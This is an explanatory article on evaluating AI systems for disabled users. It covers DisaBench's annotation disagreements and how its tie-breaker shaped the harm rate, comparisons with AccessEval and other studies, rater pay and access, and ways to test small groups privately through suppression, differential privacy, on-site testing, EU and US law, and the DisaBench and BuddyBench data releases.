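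Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, xAI's Grok-3 and Microsoft's Phi-4 answered every prompt. Four annotators, whose own experience covers mobility, neurodiversity, mental health and low vision, labelled the 525 answers as harmful or safe. Two of them judged each answer without knowing which model had written it. When they disagreed, a fifth rater decided.

### Harmful answers to ordinary questions

The raters judged 23.6% of all answers harmful, including 32.0% of Llama's, 22.9% of Grok's and 16.0% of Phi-4's. Newer models have replaced all three, so these rates are more useful for showing what kinds of harm occur than for describing current systems.

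Everyday prompts led to harmful answers 13.9% of the time. The rate was 30.3% for those about work, money and opportunities, and 50% for those about mental health that could reinforce a harmful pattern. For example, a user with agoraphobia (a fear of situations that seem hard to escape) who feels unsafe leaving home may ask for a list of everything that could go wrong outside. A complete, accurate list would answer the question but also strengthen the fear.

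Kim and colleagues also ran two automated classifiers on the answers. Of those that annotators had labelled harmful, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 1% and a hate-speech classifier flagged 2%, all in the stereotyping category. A developer who relied on such tools would miss nearly all of these harms. But this is a weak test of automated evaluation, because hate-speech classifiers are not built to detect harms such as dangerous cooking advice. The team did not report testing a language model that had been told what to look for in each category.

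The harm rate was 37.3% for prompts about vision, 30.0% for hearing and speech, and 17.5% for neurodiversity and learning. The gap between vision and neurodiversity appeared in all three models. However, each disability had different prompts, so those about vision may have been harder to answer safely.

### Noise or a real difference of view?

The two annotators gave different labels to 143 of the 525 answers, or 27%. Agreement on the other 73% sounds high, but most answers were harmless, and two people who labelled nearly everything safe would often agree by luck. *Kappa* measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

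$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On average, the annotators called 26% of answers harmful, so they would agree by chance on $0.26^2 + 0.74^2$, or about 61%, of answers. Together with the observed agreement, that gives a kappa of roughly 0.3, and Kim and colleagues report an average of 0.31.

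Kim and colleagues conclude that people in the disability community really do disagree about pity and erasure. If all four annotators had instead held the same view and sometimes chosen the wrong label at random, each would have had to mislabel about 16% of answers to produce this many disputes. Random mistakes should also affect all categories about equally, but agreement was highest for physical harm and stereotyping and lowest for erasure (0.18) and pity (0.09).

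The figures for single categories are weak evidence for this. Pity has 33 answers from 11 prompts, so its kappa has a standard error of about 0.2, too large to distinguish its 0.09 from the average of 0.31. Kappa also falls when harm is rare. If two annotators each call one answer in eight harmful, they would agree on 78% of answers by chance, so agreeing on 80% yields a kappa of only 0.09.

The team also reports that each annotator gave the highest harm ratings to prompts in the categories closest to their own disability. That would strongly suggest real differences between them, but it is hard to reconcile with the team's finding that the four annotators ranked the categories in almost the same order (a correlation of 0.99).

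*Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (Smith, Chilton and Bragg, 2026) provides better evidence. The researchers divided 110 disabled people by disability into seven groups of 15 to 18, and everyone in a group read the same short story about someone with their disability. Participants marked the sentences they considered ableist, meaning prejudiced against disabled people. Agreement within groups (kappa) ranged from 0.18 for people with reduced mobility to 0.40 for people with intellectual or learning disabilities. In one story, a blind character feels "a sense of accomplishment" as the smell of fresh coffee fills the room. A third of participants found the line ableist because it treats making coffee as an achievement.

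People who share a disability often disagree about the same sentence, so choosing raters with the right diagnosis does not produce a single correct answer. Researchers could measure how much of the disagreement is noise by asking the same raters to judge the same answers again a few weeks later, but neither team reports doing this.

More raters per answer would also help. If a share $q$ of disabled people would call an answer harmful, two random raters disagree with probability $2q(1-q)$. That is 50% when opinion is evenly divided and 18% when one person in ten objects, so one disagreement is weak evidence of how contested an answer is. Ten raters would usually be enough to distinguish these two cases. Adding eight raters for each of DisaBench's 143 disputed answers would take 1,144 labels, slightly more than the 1,050 the annotators provided.

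When people really disagree about whether an output is a failure, forcing a verdict can do harm. Kim and colleagues distinguish outputs that no model should ever produce from those whose acceptability depends on the person and the context. Expressions of pity often belong to the second group. *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (2026) warns that language models tend to replace pain and suffering with positive language, which leaves out part of many people's lives. If a benchmark penalised every sad sentence about disability, developers would have a reason to make their models even more cheerful.

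Norms also vary by place. Kim and colleagues note that "handicapped" is an official term in French but offensive in English. Annotators considered half of the 18 prompts with contested terms to be relevant only in certain regions. In *Disability Across Cultures*, Phutane and Vashistha examine whether Western and Indian language models can recognise ableist harm in India.

### The rater who settled the disputes

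DisaBench's fifth rater had red-teaming expertise but no lived experience of disability. This person labelled 57 of the 143 disputed answers harmful and 86 safe. The agreed labels contain only 67 harmful answers, so the fifth rater's decisions account for 46% of all the harm the benchmark reports. The headline rate depends heavily on how evaluators treat the disputes:

| Treatment of the 143 disputed answers | Harmful answers | Rate |
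|---|---|---|
| Count all as safe | 67 of 525 | 12.8% |
| Leave them out | 67 of 382 | 17.5% |
| Follow the fifth rater | 124 of 525 | 23.6% |
| Count all as harmful | 210 of 525 | 40.0% |

In every disputed case, annotators with lived experience had disagreed about whether there was harm. Choosing at random would have labelled about 72 of these cases harmful, so the fifth rater leaned towards safe by more than chance easily explains. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this rater flagged fewer subtle harms than annotators whose experience matched the category, and they take this as evidence that lived experience matters. If they are right, it is also a reason not to let this rater settle the disputes.

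One defence is that someone has to break ties and that an outsider has no stake in disputes within the community. The three models also ranked the same with and without the disputed answers. But a benchmark that reports a harm rate needs more than a stable ranking. Kim and colleagues recommend using several adjudicators in future. Evaluators could also publish the range from 12.8% to 40.0% to show readers how much is contested.

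### Earlier comparisons of disabled raters and AI

For *I wouldn't say offensive but*, Gadiraju, Kane and colleagues (2023) ran 19 online focus groups in which 56 disabled people talked to a Google chatbot and discussed its replies. The replies overemphasized wheelchairs and included stories in which strangers rescued helpless disabled people. One story ignored wheelchair basketball and had Tom only cheering while his friends played.

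Participants rarely called such replies offensive or toxic, the terms that annotation forms usually provide. They suggested 33 other terms, including "dehumanizing" and "violation of autonomy". Many preferred positive stories but accepted sad ones that were realistic and did not blame the disability itself. The study found kinds of harm that existing forms did not list, but it did not estimate how often they occur.

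Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024), in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, put numbers on the gap between people and machines. They collected 200 social media comments, 175 of them ableist, and had 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled people rate them from 1 to 10, alongside three toxicity classifiers and four language models of the time. The average ratings for the ableist comments were:

| Rater | Toxicity | Ableism |
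|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.1 | 7.2 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| Toxicity classifiers | 3.3 to 4.0 | not rated |
| GPT-4 | 6.3 | 7.7 |
| Gemini | 5.3 | 5.5 |
| Claude | 6.5 | 8.2 |
| Llama | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Disabled raters scored the comments about a point higher than non-disabled raters, while the classifiers' scores were three to four points too low. The language models came much closer, but they missed some disguised insults. For example, disabled raters gave a toxicity score of 9.7 to a comment calling autism a gift that makes people smart, while GPT-4 gave it 3.8.

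Some models also overestimated ableism. One comment pointed out that a common word for people with dwarfism is a slur. Claude rated the comment 6.6 for ableism and Llama rated it 6.0, but disabled people rated it 1.3. A moderation system with this fault would remove posts in which disabled people object to abuse. Phutane and colleagues could find the fault only because they included 25 harmless comments in their evaluation.

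The study by Phutane and colleagues complements DisaBench by directly comparing disabled and non-disabled raters, which DisaBench did not do. All of DisaBench's annotators had both professional expertise and lived experience, so its results cannot separate the effects of the two. However, Phutane and colleagues averaged six or seven disabled people's ratings of each comment, which hides any disagreement among them.

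Smith and colleagues showed over 100 disabled people two sets of notes on the ableism in a story, one by GPT-4o and one combining the comments of disabled annotators. Participants agreed with both sets about equally often, and 44% preferred the AI's notes, compared with 23% who preferred the human ones. This gives only limited support for replacing disabled raters with AI. GPT-4o had drafted the summaries of the human comments, which the researchers then edited, so the comparison was not purely between people and a machine. Participants also rated only the phrases that one of the sets had highlighted, so the study shows that they found the AI's objections reasonable, but not how many harms the AI overlooked.

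### AccessEval, the automated alternative

*AccessEval* (Panda, Agarwal and Patel, 2025) tested 21 models and describes no role for disabled raters. GPT-4o wrote 234 neutral questions, such as how to plan an emergency fund, and 2,106 versions of them that each mention one of nine types of disability. A word-list tool scored the tone of each answer, a classifier scored its attitude towards people, and another language model judged its accuracy and completeness.

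For each measure $M$, they report the share of pairs in which the answer to the disability version scored at least 5% lower:

$$\Delta_M = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[M_{\text{neutral},i}-M_{\text{disability},i} \ge 0.05\,M_{\text{neutral},i}\right].$$

Tone scores got worse in 50% to 62% of pairs, depending on the model. This measure leaves out the pairs that improved. If mentioning a disability merely shuffled the scores, nearly half the pairs would get worse and nearly half would get better. Tone scores can also fall simply because an answer repeats a phrase such as "hearing loss". Separate significance tests on the judge's scores did show lower averages for every model, so the decline is real, but the percentages exaggerate it. Reporting how many pairs improved would fix this.

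The judge's findings are more useful. The models recommended screen readers to deaf people and captions to blind people, and one invented a credit card programme for people with mental health conditions. Quality fell most often when a question mentioned a speech impairment (48% of pairs).

This design can show that a model gives disabled people worse answers than it gives others. DisaBench cannot, because its prompts have no matching neutral versions. The design also takes few enough resources to cover 21 models. But a judge looking for completeness would give high marks to a thorough list of dangers for someone with agoraphobia, and gushing praise for ordinary tasks raises a tone score.

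The three people who checked AccessEval's judge had a kappa of 0.76, far higher agreement than among DisaBench's annotators. Panda and colleagues do not state whether any of the three was disabled. The higher agreement doesn't make AccessEval a better evaluation, because its checkers were answering an easier question. Most people can see that a screen reader doesn't help with hearing loss, but whether a sentence is pitying depends much more on who reads it.

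The choice of method also changes which group seems worst served. Prompts about vision had the highest harm rate in DisaBench, but in AccessEval the judge's scores fell for vision in only 37% of pairs, one of the lowest figures. In *Who Gets Left Behind?*, Dash, Bangera and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models 35 general questions about accessibility and had another model record which disabilities each answer covered. Several models covered vision in more than 90% of their answers, but coverage of speech rarely exceeded 30%. A model can evidently know a lot about blindness and still give blind people dangerous advice. An evaluator who used only one of these tests could focus improvements on the wrong group.

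### Objections to DisaBench

The workshop participants came through a disability employee network, so people who do not work, school pupils and many people with severe intellectual disabilities could not take part. A group of 100 is a good size for discovering kinds of harm, because if one in twenty people in the network had met a particular failure, the chance that none of the 100 participants had met it is 0.6%. This calculation does not apply to groups outside the network. A school choosing an AI tutor can use DisaBench's categories, but it should ask its own pupils what is missing.

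Kim and colleagues acknowledge that no annotator was Deaf or hard of hearing and explain that they relied on workshop participants and published research for those areas. These sources helped them define the harms, but annotators without the relevant experience still judged the answers about hearing. If lived experience reveals subtle harms, as the team argues, the 30.0% rate for hearing and speech may be too low.

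Eight of the twelve categories have only 10 to 12 prompts, too few for a precise harm rate, so Kim and colleagues describe several of their findings as directional. The small numbers matter less for finding faults, since one answer that tells a blind person to touch a hot pan is enough to justify a fix.

Microsoft also makes one of the three models it tested, and that model had the lowest harm rate. Hiding the models' names from the annotators protects against favouritism in the labelling, but not in the choice of prompts or categories. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their employer may have a motive to define harms in ways it can easily address. They plan to publish the prompts and answers, so a disability organisation could relabel all 525. They will withhold the original labels to protect the annotators' privacy, so outsiders cannot check those directly.

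The most serious objection is that the disabled contributors had little power. They could veto a category of harm, but they could not keep one unless it also showed up in the models' answers. This rule would leave out a harm that appears only after weeks of use, such as a pupil gradually losing confidence. Nothing in the paper suggests that the contributors had a say in how the team resolved disputes or in what Microsoft did with the results.

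The reply is that control over definitions is real power, because a harm that is not on the list is never scored. It is also more power than participants had in the 2023 focus groups, where they suggested terms and the researchers drew the conclusions. Both points are fair, but this is still a limited form of participation. The obvious next step is for disabled people's own organisations to run the evaluation.

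### Evaluations by disability and patient organisations

For *The AI Quagmire* (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, 2026), the American Foundation for the Blind surveyed 1,070 disabled and 665 non-disabled Americans who use AI, and 19 disability organisations helped shape the questions. The questions covered topics that a benchmark of chatbot answers leaves out. Only 49% of blind and low-vision people who had ridden in a self-driving car said the ride was fully accessible, compared with 75% of sighted riders. Some job applicants had to turn off their assistive technology to take an automated test.

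The survey also shows a limit of asking users. Disabled people who used AI captions rated them less accurate than non-disabled users did, but disabled people who used AI descriptions of images rated those *more* accurate, likely because a blind person often cannot check a description against the picture. Evaluators can learn from blind users what a description needs to contain, but someone who can see the picture has to check whether it is true. For example, *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025), a study of captions for product photographs, applies the first point by building its test of four models around the information blind and low-vision people need.

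Even a survey run by a disability organisation can under-represent some disabled people. Silverman and colleagues offered their survey in plain language, by phone and in American Sign Language, but only nine participants had an intellectual disability, and 72% of all participants had at least a bachelor's degree.

Patient organisations have mostly supplied questions or complaints and left the marking to others. *PanCanBench* (2026) tests language models on real questions that patients and carers put to the helpline of the Pancreatic Cancer Action Network, a US charity. These questions are more realistic than ones a model would invent. But experts wrote the marking criteria and an AI judge applied them, so patients did not decide what counted as a good answer.

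The patient body Healthwatch England collects people's accounts of AI in health care. Its *AI in NHS care* (2026) quotes a person with learning difficulties and speech problems who wanted to order a prescription and complained that the system "won't understand me like a real human". Such reports are useful for finding failures that nobody thought to test for. They cannot show how common a failure is, and people who cannot get past the AI system may struggle to file a complaint.

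### Pay, access and decision rights

In a UK poll of 1,032 disabled adults, 40% said that designing, developing and testing AI with disabled people is key to making it accessible (McIvor, 2026, *Business Disability Forum poll finds that disabled people are key to AI*). Participants at a UK workshop raised the concern that AI tools may displace contact with disabled users (Teaching Accessibility, 2026, *New AI and Accessibility Skills report launched, February 2026*).

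Pay for participants varies widely. Gadiraju and colleagues gave each participant $450 for about three hours, or $150 an hour, to reflect their expertise and the risk of reading distressing material. Smith and colleagues offered $4.50 for a survey they expected to take 15 minutes, or $18 an hour. It took 18 minutes on average, which lowered the rate to $15 before bonuses. They paid bonuses of up to $4 to people who needed longer, many of whom used assistive technology. Without such bonuses, a flat fee pays a blind participant who needs longer less per hour than a sighted one for the same work. Evaluators can avoid this by paying by the hour.

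Access needs money and planning too. Gadiraju and colleagues provided sign language interpreters and, in one group, a person who could relay the words of a participant whose speech was hard to understand. For practical reasons, the recruiting company sometimes scheduled three deaf or three blind people together, which helped people discuss shared experiences but made it harder to see where groups disagree. The DisaBench team limited annotation sessions to 60 to 90 minutes and let annotators pass on categories they found distressing.

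Letting the people affected make these decisions takes few resources by comparison, but evaluators have to give them that power before the results arrive. For an AI tutor, a school could ask a panel of disabled pupils and their parents to list the failures that matter, set the limit above which the school will not use the tool, and choose who settles disputed answers. It could also agree in advance to publish the panel's objections alongside the score. If the panel splits over whether the tutor's encouragement is patronising, the school can let each pupil turn it off instead of holding a majority vote.

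## How can a small group be tested without exposing its members?

An evaluator can withhold results for the smallest groups, add random noise to the published results, or run the test where the records are kept and release only totals. Every option loses information, and small groups lose the most because each member accounts for a large part of the result. If a school has only one blind pupil and reports that its AI reading tutor answered 60% of blind pupils' questions correctly, it has published that pupil's results.

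### How few details identify someone

Removing names does little to hide people with rare conditions. Suppose a test record shows that a patient lives in a state of six million people and has a disease that affects one person in a million. About six people there have the disease. Adding the patient's sex leaves about three, and adding a ten-year age band will usually leave only the patient. For a condition that affects one person in ten, the same details would leave about 36,000 people.

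The person who recognises a record is often a neighbour, teacher or relative who already knows the diagnosis and now learns the rest of the record. The published cases that Reese and colleagues used to test diagnostic systems had about 16 symptoms and findings per patient, some of which a patient may have told nobody about.

Group averages can expose people too. The observational part of BuddyBench, the benchmark built from children's use of a social-skills app, includes two children with intellectual disability. If the researchers published an average for those two, either family could use its own child's score to work out the other's.

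### Leaving out small groups

The usual protection in US schools is *suppression*, which means not publishing results for groups below a minimum size. The Every Student Succeeds Act (ESSA), the main federal school law, requires states to report test results separately for students with disabilities and several other groups, unless a group is too small to give reliable information or its results would reveal personal information about a student. Federal special-education regulations also require states to report publicly each year on every school district's performance.

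Each state sets its own minimum group size under ESSA. All4Ed's *N-Size in ESSA State Plans* (2018) lists the minimums for the 50 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico as of October 2018. For public reporting, 39 of the 52 used 10 students or fewer, and the minimums ranged from 5 to 25, the highest being in Texas. For judging schools, minimums went up to 30. States can revise these numbers, and Center for Assessment's *Guidance for Addressing N-Size in School Accountability and Reporting Systems* notes that there is no standard practice for setting them. According to *Complicating "Statistical Soundness"* (2025), state agencies justified their choices partly by past practice and by what other states do.

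Protecting privacy and getting reliable results require different minimum group sizes. *How state ESSA accountability plans can shine a statistically sound light on more students* (Gordon, 2017) points out that a 2010 federal brief considered 10 students enough to protect privacy, so the argument over minimums between 10 and 30 is about reliability. EdTrust's *Reassessing ESSA Implementation* calls for a federal minimum of 10.

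Raising the minimum group size for publishing results can hide the results of many small groups. Colorado requires at least 20 students before it publishes a school's growth score, which compares students' progress with that of others who had similar earlier results. *Investigating the Relationship Between Sample Size and Reliability of Aggregate Test Score Measures* (Shear, Whitfield and Nath, 2025) reports that only 16.5% of the state's elementary schools had enough students with individual education plans to meet this minimum in 2019. With a minimum of 10, 61.8% would have met it.

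The higher minimum adds little reliability, which Shear and colleagues define as the share of the variation between schools' averages that reflects real differences. For these growth scores, reliability is 0.34 with 10 students and 0.51 with 20, and by the same formula it would take 76 students to reach 0.8. Parents would learn more from smaller groups' scores published with wide intervals than from no scores for those groups.

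A minimum size does not guarantee privacy either. If a school reports that 60 of its 80 pupils passed and that 57 of its 76 hearing pupils passed, anyone can work out that three of the four deaf pupils passed. To prevent this, the school must also withhold the hearing pupils' result. If all 12 members of a group fail, the group's score reveals every member's result, so a school may have to publish "under 10%" instead of zero. An evaluator who found that an AI tutor failed every pupil in a group might therefore be unable to report the exact result.

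Pooling several grades or years brings some groups above the minimum size. Gordon calculated that a minimum of 30 left out 38.9% of Black third-graders, and that pooling three grades reduced this to 12.4%. For American Indian and Alaska Native third-graders, the share fell only from 76.1% to 55.5%. Pooling helps the smallest groups least. North Dakota combines up to three years of data when a school has fewer than 10 students in a group, but three years of results from the state's four deaf-blind students would come mostly from the same four people.

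Instead of suppressing a small group's result, evaluators can also estimate it with a model that uses other groups' results. AIR's *An Appraisal of Small Area Estimation Methods to Explore Expansion of State Subgroup Reporting on NAEP* tests whether model estimates for groups below the national school survey's 62-student minimum are more accurate than direct estimates from exactly 62 students. This is a fair test of reliability because the rule already accepts direct estimates from 62 students, but a more accurate estimate does not necessarily protect privacy better.

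### Adding noise

*Differential privacy* limits how much any one person's record can affect what an evaluator publishes. A procedure is ε-differentially private if changing one person's record multiplies the probability of any published result by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so a smaller ε gives stronger protection.

Suppose each member of a group contributes one test case, and the group's size is public. Changing one test case changes the number of right answers by at most one. The evaluator can therefore add noise to that number from a *Laplace distribution*, whose density at $x$ is proportional to $e^{-\varepsilon|x|}$. Shifting this curve by one changes its height by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, which is what the definition allows. The noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}/\varepsilon$, or about 1.4 answers at ε = 1.

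An error of 1.4 answers is 14 percentage points for a group of 10 and 0.14 points for a group of 1,000. The table combines this error with ordinary sampling error, in percentage points, for a system that is right 80% of the time.

| Group size | Sampling error | Privacy noise at ε = 1 | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.6 | 14.1 | 19.0 |
| 25 | 8.0 | 5.7 | 9.8 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 1.4 | 4.2 |
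| 1,000 | 1.3 | 0.14 | 1.3 |

At this accuracy, the privacy noise is larger than the sampling error for groups of 12 or fewer, but it hardly matters for groups of 100. The noise can also produce impossible results. If the system is right about 9 of 10 people, the published count has an 18% chance of being above 10.

Measuring each person repeatedly requires more noise. If six pupils do 20 tasks each, changing one pupil's record can change the total by 20 answers, so the noise must be 20 times as large as it would be with one task each. That is about 24 percentage points on the score for all 120 answers, which would hide most differences an evaluator is looking for.

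Every extra statistic also weakens the protection. If an evaluator publishes five scores for the same ten people, each with ε = 1, the total ε can reach 5. To keep the total at 1, she would have to add five times as much noise to each score, or about 70 points. She should therefore choose the one or two scores that matter most before testing a small group.

### A model that supplies its own noise

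In *Differential Privacy Guarantees in Small Area Estimation*, Das and Drechsler (2026) ask how much privacy a standard method of small-area estimation already provides. They use a Bayesian version of the Fay–Herriot model, which gives a probability distribution for each group's true value. An agency would normally publish the middle of that distribution, but Das and Drechsler propose publishing one random draw from it. The draw equals the usual estimate plus noise whose variance matches the model's uncertainty about the group's true value.

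This noise is drawn from a normal distribution, so it cannot meet the strict definition of differential privacy. It meets a relaxed version that adds a second number, δ, a small probability by which results may exceed the ε limit.

They applied the method to poverty rates in 2,462 areas of the United States and to smoking rates in 52 areas of Washington state. The median area had 1,217 respondents in the poverty data and 120 in the smoking data.

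| | Poverty, δ = 10⁻⁷ | Smoking, δ = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Median ε | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| Areas with the weakest tenth of guarantees | above 3.4 | above 13.2 |
| Weakest guarantee | 11.4 | 45.6 |

The weakest privacy guarantee, an ε of 45.6, gives no practical protection. It applies to an area with 42 respondents, one of whom counted 10.4 times as much as the average respondent.

Unequal survey weights were the main reason the privacy guarantees were weak in the poverty data. If every respondent within an area had counted equally, the median ε would have been about 0.24. An evaluator can often get equal weights by drawing a simple random sample within each group. Publishing results for all the areas weakened privacy only slightly more than publishing those for the most exposed area alone, because changing one person's record mainly affects that person's own area.

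Das and Drechsler do not report how much accuracy the method loses, but the loss can be calculated if the model is correct. The noise has the same variance as the estimate's error, so the expected squared error doubles and the typical error grows by about 41%.

In the earlier example of a group with ten test cases, the usual estimate has a typical error of about 8.5 points. A random draw has a typical error of about 12 points, which is still better than the 16 points of the group's own score. With equal weights and many groups, the draw has an ε of about 1.7 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Adding Laplace noise with the same ε to the group's own score would give a typical error of about 18 points, but would not need a δ.

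The random draw is more accurate than the group's own score only if the model gives more weight to the prediction than to that score. With that weighting, the published number is also most likely to hide a failure, because the group's results have little effect on it. One person's answer has little effect on it for the same reason.

The formal guarantee also assumes the model's variances are known, although agencies usually estimate them from the same private records. With ten cases, the variance of a group's own answers can reveal private information, since it is zero when all ten are right. Using one per-case variance for all groups reduces this problem but does not remove it.

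### Taking the test to the records

An evaluator can let approved researchers use records under a contract instead of publishing them. Researchers who want MIMIC, the American hospital database used for the MIMIC-RD test, must complete training and sign an agreement that forbids sharing the records, including by pasting them into a public chatbot. Such rules make it easier to test open models, which researchers can run on their own computers.

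Alternatively, the developer can send the system to the data holder. A hospital, for example, can run the system on its own patients' data, check the answers against confirmed diagnoses and return only the totals. The Federated Tumor Segmentation challenge worked this way. It tested programs that outline brain tumours on scans, including tumours from glioblastoma, a rare cancer, at 32 institutions without gathering the scans in one place. The programs did well on average but failed on particular kinds of data.

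Testing on site also reduces data leakage, because records that never leave the hospital are unlikely to end up in a developer's training data. But each hospital needs staff and computers, and all of them must define a correct diagnosis the same way. Outsiders cannot read the cases the system got wrong. A company that offers its model only over the internet would have to receive the records or install the model inside the hospital.

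Even a hospital's total can expose its patients if only three have the disease. Hospitals can hide their separate counts by adding random numbers that cancel in the sum. For example, one hospital adds 412 to its count, another adds 95 and a third subtracts 507, so the evaluator learns only the combined count. This requires at least three hospitals, because with two, either could subtract its own count from the total to find the other's.

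Differential privacy adds much less noise to a combined score if hospitals first combine their counts securely. Suppose 20 hospitals have three patients each. If every hospital adds its own noise at ε = 1, the noise in the combined score is about 10.5 points. If they combine their counts first and add noise once, it is about 2.4 points. For a disease with 60 known patients, that difference can determine whether a private test is worth running.

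### What the law permits

The European Union's data protection law treats information about health, including disability, as a special category that organisations may process only on limited grounds. Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, makes an exception for providers of high-risk AI systems, who may process such data if strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include many medical devices and systems that grade pupils or decide admissions.

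Providers can use the exception only if they show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must limit access, keep the data from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. They must also record why they needed the data. Simulated people have given poor estimates of failure rates, which would help a provider justify using data from real people.

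Several points remain unclear:

- A sample large enough to detect a ten-point gap may need about 200 people per group, but the Act gives no test for how many are "strictly necessary".
- Deleting the data after a correction makes it harder to check whether the next version has the same fault.
- The ban on access by other parties is hard to square with an independent audit.
- The exception covers providers, so a school that wants to test a product it has bought needs another legal ground.

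In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this paragraph with a new Article 4a. The new article would extend the exception to organisations that use AI systems and, under certain conditions, to systems that are not high-risk. Evaluators need to check which wording is in force when they run a test.

The United States has no general federal counterpart to this exception. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) generally requires written consent from a parent, or from a student aged 18 or over, before a school discloses identifiable records. A school may share them without consent for studies done on its behalf to improve instruction, under a written agreement. A district that commissions a test of an AI tutor for its deaf pupils could plausibly use this provision. It is less clear that a company could use it to test its own product for its own purposes.

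FERPA also allows schools to release records without identifying details, but they must consider whether someone in the school community could recognise the student. Removing the name of a school's only blind pupil is therefore not enough. Consent is often the practical solution in single-case studies, but the evaluator still has to check that readers can't work out a withheld score from the published ones. If five of six pupils agree to publish their scores, publishing the average of all six reveals the sixth pupil's score.

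The privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) offers two ways to de-identify health records. A hospital can remove 18 kinds of identifier, such as names, full dates and most locations smaller than a state, provided it does not know that the remaining information could identify someone. Or an expert can determine that the risk of identification is very small. Diagnoses are not on the list of 18, so a record that includes a patient's age, state and one-in-a-million disease could pass the checklist and still identify the patient. An expert's assessment is safer for rare diseases.

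HIPAA lets a hospital use its own records without patients' authorisation to assess the quality of its care. If the main purpose is to produce generalisable knowledge, the work counts as research and usually needs the patients' authorisation or a waiver from a review board. A hospital that tests a diagnostic system for its own use and later decides to publish the results may find it hard to tell which rules apply.

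### What DisaBench and BuddyBench release

The two benchmarks made for disabled people protect different groups. DisaBench contains no private conversations from users, so Kim and colleagues plan to release the definitions of harm and the annotator instructions along with the prompts and answers. They collected no data on individual workshop participants and will withhold the annotators' labels.

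Withholding the labels is justified. Only four people with lived experience of disability did the main labelling, and the paper identifies its authors as annotators. It reports that annotators gave the highest ratings to categories close to their own disability. Anyone with each annotator's ratings could therefore try to match a set of ratings to a named person and infer that person's disability.

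But outsiders cannot recheck the agreement figures or examine how the fifth rater settled disputes. A compromise would be to publish, for each answer, how many of its two annotators called it harmful, without identifying them. Readers could then see which answers were disputed and recalculate the range of harm rates. This would put the annotators at much less risk than releasing each person's labels.

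The sensitive part of BuddyBench is the children's records. Eo and colleagues replaced names with codes and removed calendar dates, and they share the real data only with the approval of two ethics boards and a data use agreement. Anyone can use the simulated copy for non-commercial purposes.

A simulated copy can still reveal real children's records, because a generator can memorise unusual children and reproduce their data. Eo and colleagues therefore audit the copy with *membership inference* attacks, which try to work out whether a particular person's record was in the original data. The audit can find leaks, but it cannot rule out that an untried attack would succeed. Training the generator with differential privacy would formally limit what it reveals about any child, but would blur the patterns of the rarest children most, including the two with intellectual disability.
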